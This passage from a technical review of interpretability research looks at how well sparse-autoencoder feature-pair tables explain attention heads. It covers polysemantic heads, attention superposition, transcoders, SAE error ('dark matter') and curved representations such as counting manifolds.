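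Automatic scores may not measure polysemanticity reliably. Mencattini and colleagues reasoned from a theoretical trade-off that an SAE with both fewer active features and a smaller error than another should be more polysemantic. On one set of Gemma SAEs, a common score based on a language model's labels rated that SAE as less polysemantic in 89% of such pairs. They suggest that the score may be unreliable. But their theorem compares the best possible SAEs of a single kind, and trained SAEs may not be optimal. A larger dictionary may also improve sparsity, accuracy and labels together, so a score that favours it isn't necessarily wrong.

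Even a correct label describes only when a feature is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that we can't predict the effect of strengthening or weakening a feature just from knowing how many concepts it represents. In a feature-pair table, the label comes from the texts that activate the feature, while the coefficient comes from the feature's direction and the head's weights.

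### Would better dictionaries solve the problem?

Different categories share fewer of their most active features in larger SAEs. Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 most active units in Gemma 2 2B for each of several categories of text or word, and measured how many appeared on every list. For four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% among the model's own neurons (here, the coordinates of its hidden state) and 18% in an SAE with 16,000 features. An SAE with 65,000 features had less overlap than the 16,000-feature one, both on this dataset and on all four others.

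The larger SAE also had fewer active features per token, so size may not explain the whole improvement. The measure is also rough, because a feature for scientific writing could be active on both nouns and verbs without being polysemantic. With four times as many features on each side, the table for each head has sixteen times as many entries, about 4.3 billion.

Newer SAE designs help some features more than others. Zhang and Wang's ranking accuracies for four designs are:

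| SAE design | Most dominant quarter | Least dominant quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ReLU | 60.5% | 62.1% |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.6% |
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | 66.5% |

TopK keeps a fixed number of features active on each token, and BatchTopK fixes the average over a batch of tokens. Matryoshka SAEs are nested, so the first part of the dictionary must also work alone. All three do better than the standard design on the least dominant features, but they gain at most about a point on the most dominant ones. The designs were not all tested on the same models, so small differences between rows may not mean much. The P-anneal design reached 67.1% on the most dominant quarter of features, which suggests progress is possible there.

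Changing what the SAE has to reconstruct may also help. Cui and colleagues give less weight to the more polysemantic dimensions of the activation and report more interpretable features. In the toy model of Mencattini and colleagues, however, even a better-designed SAE has to use more active features, accept more error or learn from data in which the concepts occur together less often. Using more active features is feasible, but it makes tables longer, and the near-total disagreement between seeds at the densest setting suggests that it may have other drawbacks.

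Another explanation is that a feature may be a real unit of the model and seem mixed only because we have no word for it. Zhang and colleagues treat polysemanticity as relative to human vocabulary. They cite Cammarata, who argues that neurons that seem polysemantic often detect a single coherent pattern.

We can test this for a given head without relying on labels. We collect texts in which the feature is active because of one apparent concept and texts in which it is active because of the other, then compare the full contribution to the attention score in each group, including the error terms. With strengths of +0.8 and −0.6, the two groups would differ sharply, which would mean that this head responds differently to two concepts the dictionary has merged. If the contributions matched, the feature could be a single unit for this head. Another head might still respond differently to the two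 concepts, so the feature's row could be accurate in one head's table and misleading in another's.

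## What if one head does several jobs, or several heads share one?

Researchers make feature-pair tables one head at a time, which assumes that a head is a sensible unit to explain. If a head does several jobs, its table mixes them, and if several heads share a job, each head's table shows only part of it. Better features would not solve either problem.

### Three jobs in one head

The clearest example of a head with several jobs is an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic researchers first studied it as a line-width head. It attends from one line break to the previous one and, together with character-counting heads in the layer before, computes the length of the line. When Luger and colleagues examined the same head on general text, they found two more jobs. When the tokenizer splits a long word, such as "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", the head attends from the second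 piece to the first. It is also the head mentioned earlier that links the two tokens of a year.

These seemingly different jobs could still be one job, because different tokens can produce similar activations inside a head. To check, Luger and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They took the token pairs that produced the head's largest outputs and ran PCA separately on the query vectors, key vectors and outputs. They coloured each pair by job, using simple rules about its tokens. For example, a pair counted as a year if the key was "1", the query was a three-digit number and the two were adjacent. In all three plots, the jobs formed separate clusters within the first few components.

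PCA can mislead here because two groups of query vectors may differ in a direction in which no key vector has a component, and that difference has no effect on the attention score. Luger and colleagues treat the plots as a source of hypotheses. They are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic because the clusters agree with the token patterns and few examples fall outside the three jobs. A more direct test would be to build a separate head for each job and check that together they reproduce the original head's output. They propose this test but have not carried it out.

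Even with the jobs separated, the description of each can be incomplete. The QK attributions did not reveal the head's limit at 1986, and Luger and colleagues do not explain it. The missing years are only 13 of the 1,000 that the tokenizer splits in this way, but they are recent and so probably common in the training text. Another head might handle them, though nobody has tested this. In that case, the odd limit would come from looking at only one part of a shared job.

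If a head does three jobs, a table of weights ranks the pairs for all three together, so the job with the largest coefficients can fill the top of the list. A QK attribution shows only the job that is active on the chosen prompt, so a researcher who studied this head only on dates would get a clear table but misunderstand what the head does.

Luger and colleagues found this head without much searching and expect to find more like it, although they call it about as clean an example as they have. Their expectation fits the estimate for GPT-2 Small in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs*.

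### One job that looks like many

Haiku's answer-selection head, which helps the model choose an option in multiple-choice questions, seems to do several jobs. On general text, none of the examples where it attended most strongly were multiple-choice questions. PCA showed one continuous cloud with no clusters, so it didn't help determine whether the head does one job or several.

The QK and OV attributions were more useful. In every example that Luger and colleagues examined, the OV circuit copied whatever was stored at the attended token. The QK circuit matched a key feature that marks some content as relevant with a query feature that is active when the model is about to produce that content. In a multiple-choice question, the marked content is the correct answer. The same pattern held in a sentiment-classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, but with entirely different features.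 For instance, the multiple-choice query feature is never active together with the sentiment key feature.

To find out whether the head treats these features alike, Luger and colleagues projected the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that landed nearby. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in broader contexts than multiple choice. These features are almost perpendicular to one another in the residual stream, so the key matrix brings them together. They found a similar result on the query side. When they did the same for a year feature in the line-width head, the closest features were all about years.

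Their best guess is that the answer-selection head does one job, helping the model repeat earlier content by identifying what it is about to mention. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples. They also lack a description precise enough to test, since "copies the relevant content" would fit almost any example in which the model repeats something.

A table of weights could make this head look more complicated than it is. Suppose ten features for relevant content all project to nearly the same key vector, and ten matching query features all project to nearly the same query vector. The table then has 100 entries of similar size, even though the head does only one job. If each kind of content occurs only with its own query feature, 90 of those entries link features that never interact. So we can't work out how many jobs a head does from the number of rows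 or the variety of their labels.

Luger and colleagues suspect that the job needs many dimensions. Copying certainly can need many, because the head has to move whatever content the text contains, and a map that always writes along one direction can't do that. Researchers have interpreted units with roughly two to six dimensions. If some attention jobs need nearly all of a head's 64 or 128 dimensions, the right unit will be hard to visualise or describe even after researchers find it.

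### Why heads differ from neurons

An MLP neuron adds one fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. If it responds equally to French text and to dates, later layers receive the same vector from it in both cases and need other neurons to tell the two apart. Luger and colleagues define superposition to include this case. Their definition is broader than storing more concepts than there are dimensions. It would also include two neurons that represent two perpendicular concepts at 45° to the neuron axes, even though there is room for both concepts.

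A head's output depends on the token it attends to, and a head with 64 dimensions can write in up to 64 independent directions. The line-width head could write information about years in one direction and line breaks in another, and a later layer could read the year from this head alone. A head can therefore do unrelated jobs on its own, so its polysemanticity doesn't imply superposition. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether other heads share the line-width head's jobs.

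The January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results, describes an exception to the contrast with neurons. In a one-layer model trained to have very sparse neuron activity, one neuron responded to unrelated phrases such as "it's" and "many of". No other neuron was active to tell them apart, but the model still made sensible predictions for each because the residual stream held the missing information.

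### A toy model and its correction

Anthropic's first toy model of attention superposition used skip-trigrams, such as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", in which an earlier token and the current token together predict the next one. A single head can't handle both of these examples without the errors described earlier.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2023) describes small one-layer transformers trained on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than they would by chance. When there were more incompatible skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads. The researchers interpreted this as superposition and warned that studying a head in isolation could be misleading.

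Two months later, they had worked out how a two-head version can solve the task, and the July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) describes the algorithm. One head always attends to the current token, so from "in" it raises "mind" whether or not "keep" came earlier. The other attends to "keep" if it is present, and then has no effect on the prediction. If "keep" is absent, it attends to the current token and cancels the other head's output. With illustrative numbers, the effects on the logit of "mind" are:

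| | "Keep" came earlier | No "keep" |
|---|---|---|
| Head that attends to the current token | +2 | +2 |
| Head that attends to "keep" if present | 0 | −2 |
| Total | +2 | 0 |

Two heads can handle a large number of skip-trigrams perfectly in this way, so the model has no shortage of heads. The researchers were no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word. (The models they trained didn't separate the two roles this cleanly and instead divided the skip-trigrams between the heads.)

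The algorithm still shows how feature-pair tables can mislead. In a table for the head that looks for "keep", the pair of "in" and "keep" would be prominent, but the head contributes nothing when it attends to "keep". It contributes only when "keep" is absent, and that contribution makes sense only when combined with the other head's output.

*An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a post on LessWrong, describes a two-head model that solves a related task with perfect accuracy. The heads divide the important earlier tokens between them, and their outputs add up to the right answer. Each head ranks the tokens in its own order and usually puts all its attention on the highest-ranked one present, so attending to a low-ranked token also indicates that the higher-ranked ones are absent. A commenter on the post argues that Anthropic's original task divides naturally between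 two heads, and that spreading an algorithm over several units does not necessarily imply superposition.

### Five behaviours in two heads

A later toy model fits the idea of superposition better. For the January 2024 issue, Anthropic researchers generated data from five imaginary heads, each with its own attention pattern and OV circuit, and trained a model to reproduce their combined output with only two heads. The model learned how much of each behaviour to put in each head, using the same proportions for the patterns and the OV circuits.

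A short calculation, which is not in the source, shows why this can work. Let $A_f$ be the attention pattern of behaviour $f$ and $V_f$ its OV circuit, and let the vector $m_f$ hold the behaviour's weights in the two heads. Multiplying out each head's mixed pattern and mixed OV circuit, and adding the two heads, gives

$$\text{output} = \sum_{f,g} (m_f \cdot m_g)\, A_f V_g\, x ,$$

where $x$ stands for the residual stream at all positions. The terms with $f = g$ are the intended behaviours. The others attend as one behaviour does but move the information that belongs to another. With three behaviours arranged in a Y, like the three concepts in the example of superposition, each intended term has a weight of 1 and each unwanted term a weight of −0.5.

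An unwanted term does harm only if $V_g$ has something to move where $A_f$ attends, which is rare when the OV circuits are sparse. This fits the researchers' finding that signs of superposition tended to disappear when the OV circuits were dense. They also report that the geometry of the learned weights strongly resembled that of the original toy models of superposition. But the two heads were given their attention patterns, so this model doesn't show how a QK circuit could produce mixed patterns. Some of the mixtures could have negative attention weights, which a softmax can't produce.

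There is also a theoretical reason to use several heads for related work. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) constructs attention layers that divide a set of relations among heads to reduce interference when the model's dimension is small. This construction shows an advantage of many small heads, but not that trained models divide their work this way.

### A link that no table would list

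Suppose eight heads each have a clear job of their own, with a leading feature pair that adds about 6 to the attention score when it is active. All eight also share a ninth job, but in each head the pair for this job adds only 1 to the score of one key token. Each head moves one unit of the relevant information per unit of attention to that token. The nine other keys all have a score of 0.

| | Pair's contribution to the score | Attention to the token | Information added by the pair |
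|---|---|---|---|
| One of the eight heads | 1 | rises from 10% to 23% | 0.13 |
| All eight heads together | 1 in each | | 1.06 |
| A single head devoted to the job | 6 | rises from 10% to 98% | 0.88 |

The eight weak links together move more information than one head devoted to the job would. But a list of the strongest pairs in each head would show eight unrelated jobs and omit the ninth, which the heads share. A QK attribution for the right prompt might put the shared pair at the top, but the small contribution and the 23% attention would make each head look unimportant. Ablating one head would remove only an eighth of the effect, and later heads might compensate for that loss.

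Adding up the eight tables wouldn't measure the job either, because each head applies its own softmax and may move different information. We would have to calculate how much the pair changes each head's attention, multiply that by what the head's OV circuit moves, and add the results. The calculation is easy once we know which pair and which heads to examine, but we can't tell either from the separate tables.

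Luger and colleagues want to find a real case in which many heads each look interpretable where their attention is strong but share another job where it is weak. They compare this to an earlier discovery of a feature for Hebrew text.

### Multi-token transcoders

To look for shared jobs in a real model, Jermyn and colleagues needed units that could span several heads. They trained multi-token transcoders, each of which learns to predict the output of an attention layer, or of the whole layer including its MLP, from the residual stream over a full text. It works as follows:

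1. At every token, an encoder like that of an SAE computes how active each feature is.
2. Each feature has a learned list of weights, one for each of the original heads. These weights mix the heads' attention patterns into a pattern for that feature.
3. The transcoder uses this pattern to move the feature's activation from the tokens where it arose to later ones.
4. At each destination, a decoder multiplies the activation that arrives by the feature's output direction and adds up the results for all features.

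Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 at a key token, with weights of 1 on one head and 0.5 on another. If those heads give the key 60% and 40% of their attention, the mixed pattern gives it 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so an activation of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 reaches the query token. Weights can also be negative. Many features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, so they compare neighbouring tokens in some way, though the researchers weren't sure why. The transcoder also has an extra pattern that leaves each activation in place, which lets it imitate computation within a single position.

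Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had readable patterns, including one that attended to whatever broke a pattern, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several of these features often had nearly the same weights on those heads.

Jermyn and colleagues then trained a restricted version in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse and attended more often between seemingly unrelated tokens. They considered this moderate evidence for attention superposition, but asked readers to treat the report as preliminary.

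The result shows that heads share work, but there could be a simpler explanation than superposition. If two heads with different patterns move the same concept, the flexible transcoder can represent this with one active feature, while the restricted version needs two. This duplication would double the restricted version's number of active features even in a layer with more heads than jobs. To establish superposition, we would also need to show that the layer carries more behaviours than it has heads.

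The same transcoders give some evidence of how many dimensions an attention job needs. Each feature can move only one kind of information, so a job like copying must appear as a group of features with similar weights on the heads. Jermyn and colleagues expected many small groups for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for induction. They found a smooth range of group sizes, with no sign of two separate kinds.

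### Jobs that span layers

Heads in different layers may also share work. Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on the heads' value vectors, which hold the information the heads can move. They trained one SAE on layer 4, one on layer 10 and one on both, choosing these layers because they had the clearest induction heads. At the same error, the joint SAE needed roughly half as many active features as the two separate ones combined.

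We would expect a saving of one half if almost every concept in one layer's values also appeared in the other's, since the joint SAE could then use one feature where the separate SAEs need two. Jermyn and colleagues call this significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers. But both layers read from the same residual stream, so a concept that stays in the stream from layer 4 to layer 10 can enter the values of both without their heads working together. Heads in both layers that do induction would also probably read similar content. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the layers share information than that their heads share a job.

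### Where a head attends and what it moves

Within one head, the QK and OV circuits have separate weights, and a feature-pair table describes only the QK circuit. But across a whole layer, certain information may tend to travel along certain routes. Jermyn and colleagues call the two circuits coupled when this happens, and they made two comparisons to look for evidence of it.

The features of multi-token transcoders looked somewhat cleaner than ordinary SAE features moved through whichever head carried each one most strongly in a given text. This was only weak evidence, because the comparison favoured each side in a different way. The SAE features could use only one head at a time but, unlike the transcoder features, could switch heads from text to text.

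For a stricter test, they trained an encoder purely as an SAE, then trained a decoder to move its features through one head each. They compared this with a single-head transcoder whose encoder had also learned from attention. The SAE-based version did somewhat better when very few features were active and the error was high, but otherwise it was about as good or substantially worse. Its features were also much harder to interpret, and often attended very broadly or to unrelated things.

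Jermyn and colleagues conclude that the circuits are probably coupled and that researchers should study them together. Part of the difference may arise simply because an encoder trained for one task usually does worse at another. Either way, the result matters for feature-pair tables, because their SAE features come from training that doesn't take attention into account. Those features may describe a token well but be poorly suited to explaining why a head attends to it. Head loadings help somewhat by using the OV circuit to choose which heads to examine, but they don't change the features.

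### No confirmed example

By April 2025, Jermyn and colleagues had become more confident that attention superposition exists, both across heads and across layers. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, still suspected that some behaviours are spread over several heads but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". These statements are compatible because the transcoder experiments compare error and sparsity over a whole layer, and nobody has used them to identify a particular behaviour and show how heads share it.

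Luger and colleagues would count a behaviour as an example of superposition across heads if it is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when we look at a few heads together. The line-width heads don't qualify because each is interpretable by itself, even though together they carry out a complex computation. *Attention Feature Tables in Gemma 2 Residual Streams* reports a suspicion of superposition but doesn't test it, so it doesn't provide an example either.

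Busigin and Pinter come closer in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (June 2026), which studies how Llama 2 7B reassembles words from pieces. They split ordinary words in two, so that "poor" became "po" and "or". They then paired each split that the model reassembled well with one that it reassembled badly and that ended in the same piece, such as "err" and "or". To measure how much a head contributes, they copied its output from the good run into the bad one and calculated how far this moved the model's late-layer representation from its level in the bad run towards its level in the good run.

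In layer 1, the second layer of the model, one head closed 17% of this gap. Two others closed 7% when copied together. Copying all three together closed 39%, more than the 24% sum of the separate results. Testing these heads separately would therefore have underestimated their joint role.

The extra 15 points could come from the MLP layers that process the heads' output rather than from superposition. These layers are nonlinear, so several small changes can have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Copying the heads' value vectors, which carry the information they move, produced almost the whole effect, while copying queries, keys or attention patterns did very little. This is unsurprising because the input was only two word pieces and a start marker, so the heads had few places to attend and there was little for a feature-pair table to explain.

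Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found parts of a small model's query and key matrices that span several heads, but they don't call this superposition. They reserve that term for cases where a layer's computations outnumber the heads they are spread over, and say that this may not be true of layers in general. Checking this requires counting the computations, which is hard when researchers can't yet tell whether a single head does one job or many, as with the answer-selection head.

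## What can a model compute with that sparse features do not represent?

A feature-pair table fully explains an attention score only if everything the head reads is a sum of linear, one-dimensional, sparse features. "Linear" means a concept has a direction in the residual stream, and the vector's length along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. "One-dimensional" means each concept needs only one direction, and "sparse" means few concepts are present on any token. Merged and split features are failures to find the right directions, but some of what the model uses may have no such direction.

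Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes several claims that researchers often conflate. The weak linear hypothesis is that models represent many things as directions. The strong version is that they represent everything they compute with in this way. Monosemanticity is the further assumption that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If the strong version and monosemanticity are both true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole model. Smith thinks the weak version is well supported and the strong one is probably false.

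A single QK attribution can succeed even if the strong version is false, because the features that matter to one head on one prompt may happen to be linear. The strong version matters for the broader claim that such tables, taken together, show how a model directs its attention.

### The case for linear features

The architecture gives some reason to expect models to represent concepts as directions. Attention heads and MLP neurons both start by computing weighted sums of the residual stream, so if one layer writes a concept as a direction, any later layer can read it in one step.

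There is also experimental evidence. Researchers have found many directions that control a model's behaviour, such as one for refusing requests. The toy models of superposition implied that SAEs should find interpretable directions, and researchers then trained SAEs that did.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) report a more general test in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. If a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, each with a typical strength when present, then each feature adds a roughly fixed amount to the vector's squared length. A linear formula should therefore be able to predict the squared length from the vector. In two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, such a formula predicted it almost perfectly. We would expect this if the linear hypothesis were true, but other arrangements could pass the same test. For example, the seven days of the week, represented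 as points on a circle, would also add a fixed amount each, even though a circle isn't one-dimensional.

### A small error can carry a whole score

Even if every concept has a direction, an SAE may miss the one that a head uses. Suppose the residual vector at a key position is (10, 1), and the SAE reconstructs it as (10, 0). The error, (0, 1), has about 1% of the vector's squared length (1 out of 101). But a head that reads only the second coordinate, and multiplies it by 4 for the current query, would compute a score of 4 from the original vector and 0 from the reconstruction.

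| Part of the key vector | Share of the squared length | Contribution to the attention score |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (10, 0) | 99% | 0 |
| Error (0, 1) | 1% | 4 |

If the only other key has a score of 0, this key gets 98% of the attention, all of it because of the error. A QK attribution would show this as one large row labelled "error", but a table of weights would not show it at all. But a large error doesn't make the table less accurate if the head ignores the directions the error lies in. A researcher can judge a dictionary for a particular head by recomputing the head's scores from the reconstructions alone and comparing them with the real scores.

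In some real models, the activations are even more lopsided than in this example. On certain tokens, a few coordinates of the residual stream take enormous values, known as massive activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lies along a single direction. Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The total is high mainly because the SAEs reconstruct that one direction well.

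That direction matters to attention, since earlier work links massive activations to attention sinks, tokens that receive attention largely regardless of their content. But most of what distinguishes one ordinary token from another lies outside that direction. Delisle and Tan show that a good score can hide a large error, but they did not measure what individual heads read, so their result does not show how much of that error affects attention.

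The distortion depends on how researchers train and test the dictionary. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was typically 2% to 5% larger, in relative terms, than the reported share. In Qwen Scope it was typically about 99 times as large, but the difference almost disappeared when Delisle and Tan excluded the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths.

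Massive activations can also make the features that do appear in a table misleading. An SAE often reconstructs the dominant direction from dozens of features that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel. In three of the models, about 63 of the 64 features active on tokens with massive activations pointed at least slightly along this direction. A QK attribution for such a token could therefore contain large positive and negative rows that have no separate meaning. Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards, which reduced the error elsewhere by 34% in Qwen and by 1% to 5% in the other models. A QK attribution could give that direction its own row, as it already does for the bias.

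Variance can also be a poor guide to what affects behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split the vector for a concept into two parts. The smaller part, made from directions to which the model's choice of words is especially sensitive, held only 6% to 7% of the variance. When the researchers replaced this part with the corresponding part of a second concept's vector, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. When they replaced the larger part instead, it appeared in 5%. The experiment used proprietary models and did not test whether an SAE would have captured the smaller part.

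### How much is dark matter?

Researchers call the part of a model's activity that SAEs leave unexplained "dark matter". Published figures for it measure different things:

| Model and dictionary | What the figure measures | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, SAEs of three sizes | Variance of the activations | Up to 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Variance of the activations, extrapolated to an unlimited SAE | About 19% |
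| Delisle and Tan's SAEs | Variance outside the dominant direction | 12% to 33% |
| An 18-layer model, with a cross-layer transcoder | Influence in attribution graphs that passes through error nodes | 39% |

Shi and colleagues point out that figures with such different denominators aren't interchangeable. None of them gives the share of an attention score that comes from error terms, which is the figure a reader of feature-pair tables would most want.

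The Gemma extrapolation fits a curve to SAEs of different sizes. For an SAE with $n$ features, the curve puts the unexplained share at $0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$. This is about 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. That limit assumes the trend continues far beyond the sizes tested, and it may not apply to other types of SAE.

Much of the error is predictable. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear formula to predict the error vector from the original activation. On held-out activations, it explained 15% to 72% of the variance, averaged over coordinates, depending on the SAE. They summarise this as about half, but an average over coordinates isn't the same as a share of the total error. A formula for the squared size of the error explained 70% to 95% of the variance in that size. Larger SAEs also mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

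The formula predicts the SAE's error from the full activation, including the part that the SAE missed, so it shows that the error has structure without identifying any concept in it. Engels and colleagues take the result to mean that SAEs are mostly failing to learn some large subspaces. Sparsity could cause this. If a model uses 50 dimensions on every token, an SAE with a limit of 60 active features is unlikely to learn to use most of them for those dimensions.

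Training SAEs on a narrower domain recovers some of this structure. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text alone. Their errors were smaller and less linearly predictable than those of the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, which suggests that the general-purpose SAEs miss some linear features that an SAE can learn.

The unpredictable part of the error is harder to remove. In the middle layers of two Gemma models, it stayed roughly constant as SAEs with the same sparsity grew. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the SAE trained on the predictable part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. The unpredictable part still matters to the model's predictions, since adding either part back to the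 reconstruction improved them roughly in proportion to that part's size.

Engels and colleagues call the unpredictable part of the SAE's error "nonlinear" error. This error may come from the SAE's encoder, which is itself non-linear, rather than from a non-linear code in the model. For the SAE they tested, a linear function of its output alone could predict half of the variance in the nonlinear error.

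### Circles and counts

Engels and a different group of colleagues found evidence against one-dimensional features in the language models Mistral and Llama. These models represent the days of the week as points around a circle in a two-dimensional plane, and they represent the months in the same way.

A circle suits the days of the week because moving forward three days is the same rotation from any starting day. But the model cannot identify the day from a single direction. With seven equally spaced days, the direction for Monday reads 1 on Monday and 0.62 on both Tuesday and Sunday, so the model needs both dimensions to tell those two days apart. Shi and colleagues note that the circles contradict the assumption of one dimension per concept but are consistent with linearity, because each circle lies in a plane that can be read with a matrix.

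*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the line-width head, gives the most detailed example. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The researchers removed the line breaks from prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks correctly. To do this, it has to track the number of characters so far in the line, compare it with the line width, and check whether the next word fits.

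Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. A linear formula can still predict the count from the residual stream with 98.5% of the variance explained, so a good linear fit doesn't show that the model stores the count along one direction. The researchers argue that the curve is a good compromise, because a single direction couldn't keep neighbouring counts sufficiently distinct and 150 perpendicular directions would take up too many of the stream's dimensions.

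The interventions support this account. Removing the subspace that contains the curve greatly increased the model's errors when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. In one prompt with a count of 42, altering only the position within the six-dimensional subspace changed whether the model broke the line. These results are good evidence that the model uses the curve, beyond the fact that researchers can find it there.

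In later work on open models, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* also finds SAE features that are each most active over a particular range of positions, and reports that automatic labels often miss what these features do in counting. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeats part of Anthropic's study on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and reports a contrary result, so the details of the curve may differ between models.

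### Comparing two counts by rotation

The model represents the current character count and the line width as positions on curves. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose QK circuit rotates one curve onto the other with an offset, so the attention score is high when the two numbers differ by a certain amount. Together, several heads with different offsets give a precise estimate of the characters remaining in the line.

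A circle is enough to show how this works. Suppose the query token stores the current count $c$ and the key token stores the line width $w$, each as a point on a circle at 3° per character. The matrix $W_{QK}$ rotates by 60°, which corresponds to 20 characters. The dot product of two points on a circle is the cosine of the angle between them, so the score is

$$s = \cos\big(3^\circ \times (w - c - 20)\big).$$

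It reaches its maximum of 1 when exactly 20 characters remain, whatever the line width. Now suppose the dictionary has features for counts of 20, 40, 60 and 80 and for widths of 40, 60, 80 and 100. The table of weights for this head is:

| | Key: width 40 | Key: width 60 | Key: width 80 | Key: width 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Query: count 20** | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Query: count 40** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
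| **Query: count 60** | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Query: count 80** | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A single rotation produces all 16 entries. A list of the largest entries would show four attractions and two repulsions as separate interactions, without showing that they all express the rule "20 characters remain".

A QK attribution divides the rule further when a value falls between two features. At a count of 40 and a width of 60, the attribution has one row of 1. At a count of 30 and a width of 50, the features for 20 and 40 are equally active at the query, and the features for 40 and 60 are equally active at the key. All four activations are about 0.58. The score is still 1, but the attribution splits it into four rows of 0.33, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.17.

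The real curve bends through more dimensions than this circle, so the model can tell closer counts apart. The bending has a side effect that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. Vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, vectors for more distant counts point in partly opposite directions, and vectors for counts even further apart are similar again. A feature-pair table for a real counting head could therefore contain bands of positive and negative entries that result from the curve's shape and serve no separate function. Gurnee and colleagues say that ringing can also be seen as a kind of interference weight.

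### Can a dictionary describe the curve in pieces?

A defender of sparse features can reply that a dictionary describes a curve well if it has enough features. The line-breaking study gives this reply a good deal of support. Ten features cover the character counts up to 150, each active over its own range, such as 35–55 or 45–65. Usually two or three neighbouring features are active together, and their combination closely follows the curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions. Gurnee and colleagues regard features and geometry as two valid descriptions of the same object. They made little progress when they first tried to study the task without features, and they learned from the attribution graph which quantities the model tracks.

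The expansion of the attention score also remains valid under curvature, because the score is still bilinear and the error terms contain whatever the pieces fail to reconstruct. But curvature makes it harder to understand why the entries have the values they do.

A feature dictionary does not record that the feature for 35–55 is next to the one for 45–65, though this order is what makes the features a count. Scherlis similarly argues in a forum comment that in circular representations, the amount of overlap between directions shows which items are close together. On the usual account of superposition, the amount of overlap should mean nothing, because directions overlap only when there isn't enough room.

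Steering one feature also differs from changing the count. Strengthening only the feature for counts of 45–65 may move the vector off the curve, to a point that corresponds to no count. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this by replacing the whole representation of the count with the average vector for another count.

We can recover some of the geometry from a full table. In the table above, each of the two middle rows is the sum of the rows directly above and below it. The rows for 20 and 60, for example, add up to 0.5, 1, 0.5 and −0.5, which is the row for 40. Independent connections would follow this rule only by coincidence. The rule is a check for two dimensions, and it extends the product check on the groups of four in the Gemma tables, where the products agreed because one axis was enough. The product check fails here because a rotation needs two dimensions. The two-dimensional check requires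 the complete block of entries, including the small ones that a ranked list leaves out.

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the extra pieces and interactions that a dictionary creates, and adding features can increase this tax. Shi and colleagues cite tests on Llama 3.1 8B in which five types of dictionary used far more features to cover curves than the curves have dimensions. Smith notes that, in the extreme case, a dictionary could have one feature for every example it was trained on, and so reconstruct them all but explain nothing. Smith compares this to a Borges character with a perfect memory who invents a separate name for every number, and so loses what makes the numbers a system.

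The geometric description has drawbacks too. Researchers have to guess which quantity the model is tracking and collect examples for every value. This is manageable for a character count, but Gurnee and colleagues expect it to be difficult for concepts that can't easily be put on a scale.

### Codes that depend on size

Some networks store information in a way that no set of directions captures. Engels and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Csordás and others, who trained small recurrent networks on synthetic sequences. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary. They learned "onion-like" representations, which encode an item's place in the sequence by the size of its contribution rather than its direction.

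The following two-letter code is simpler than the one in the study, but shows why this is a problem. Give the letters A and B perpendicular directions. Store the first letter at strength 1 and the second at strength 0.1, and add them:

| Sequence | A direction | B direction | Second letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB | 0 | 1.1 | B |
| BA | 0.1 | 1 | A |
| AB | 1 | 0.1 | B |
| AA | 1.1 | 0 | A |

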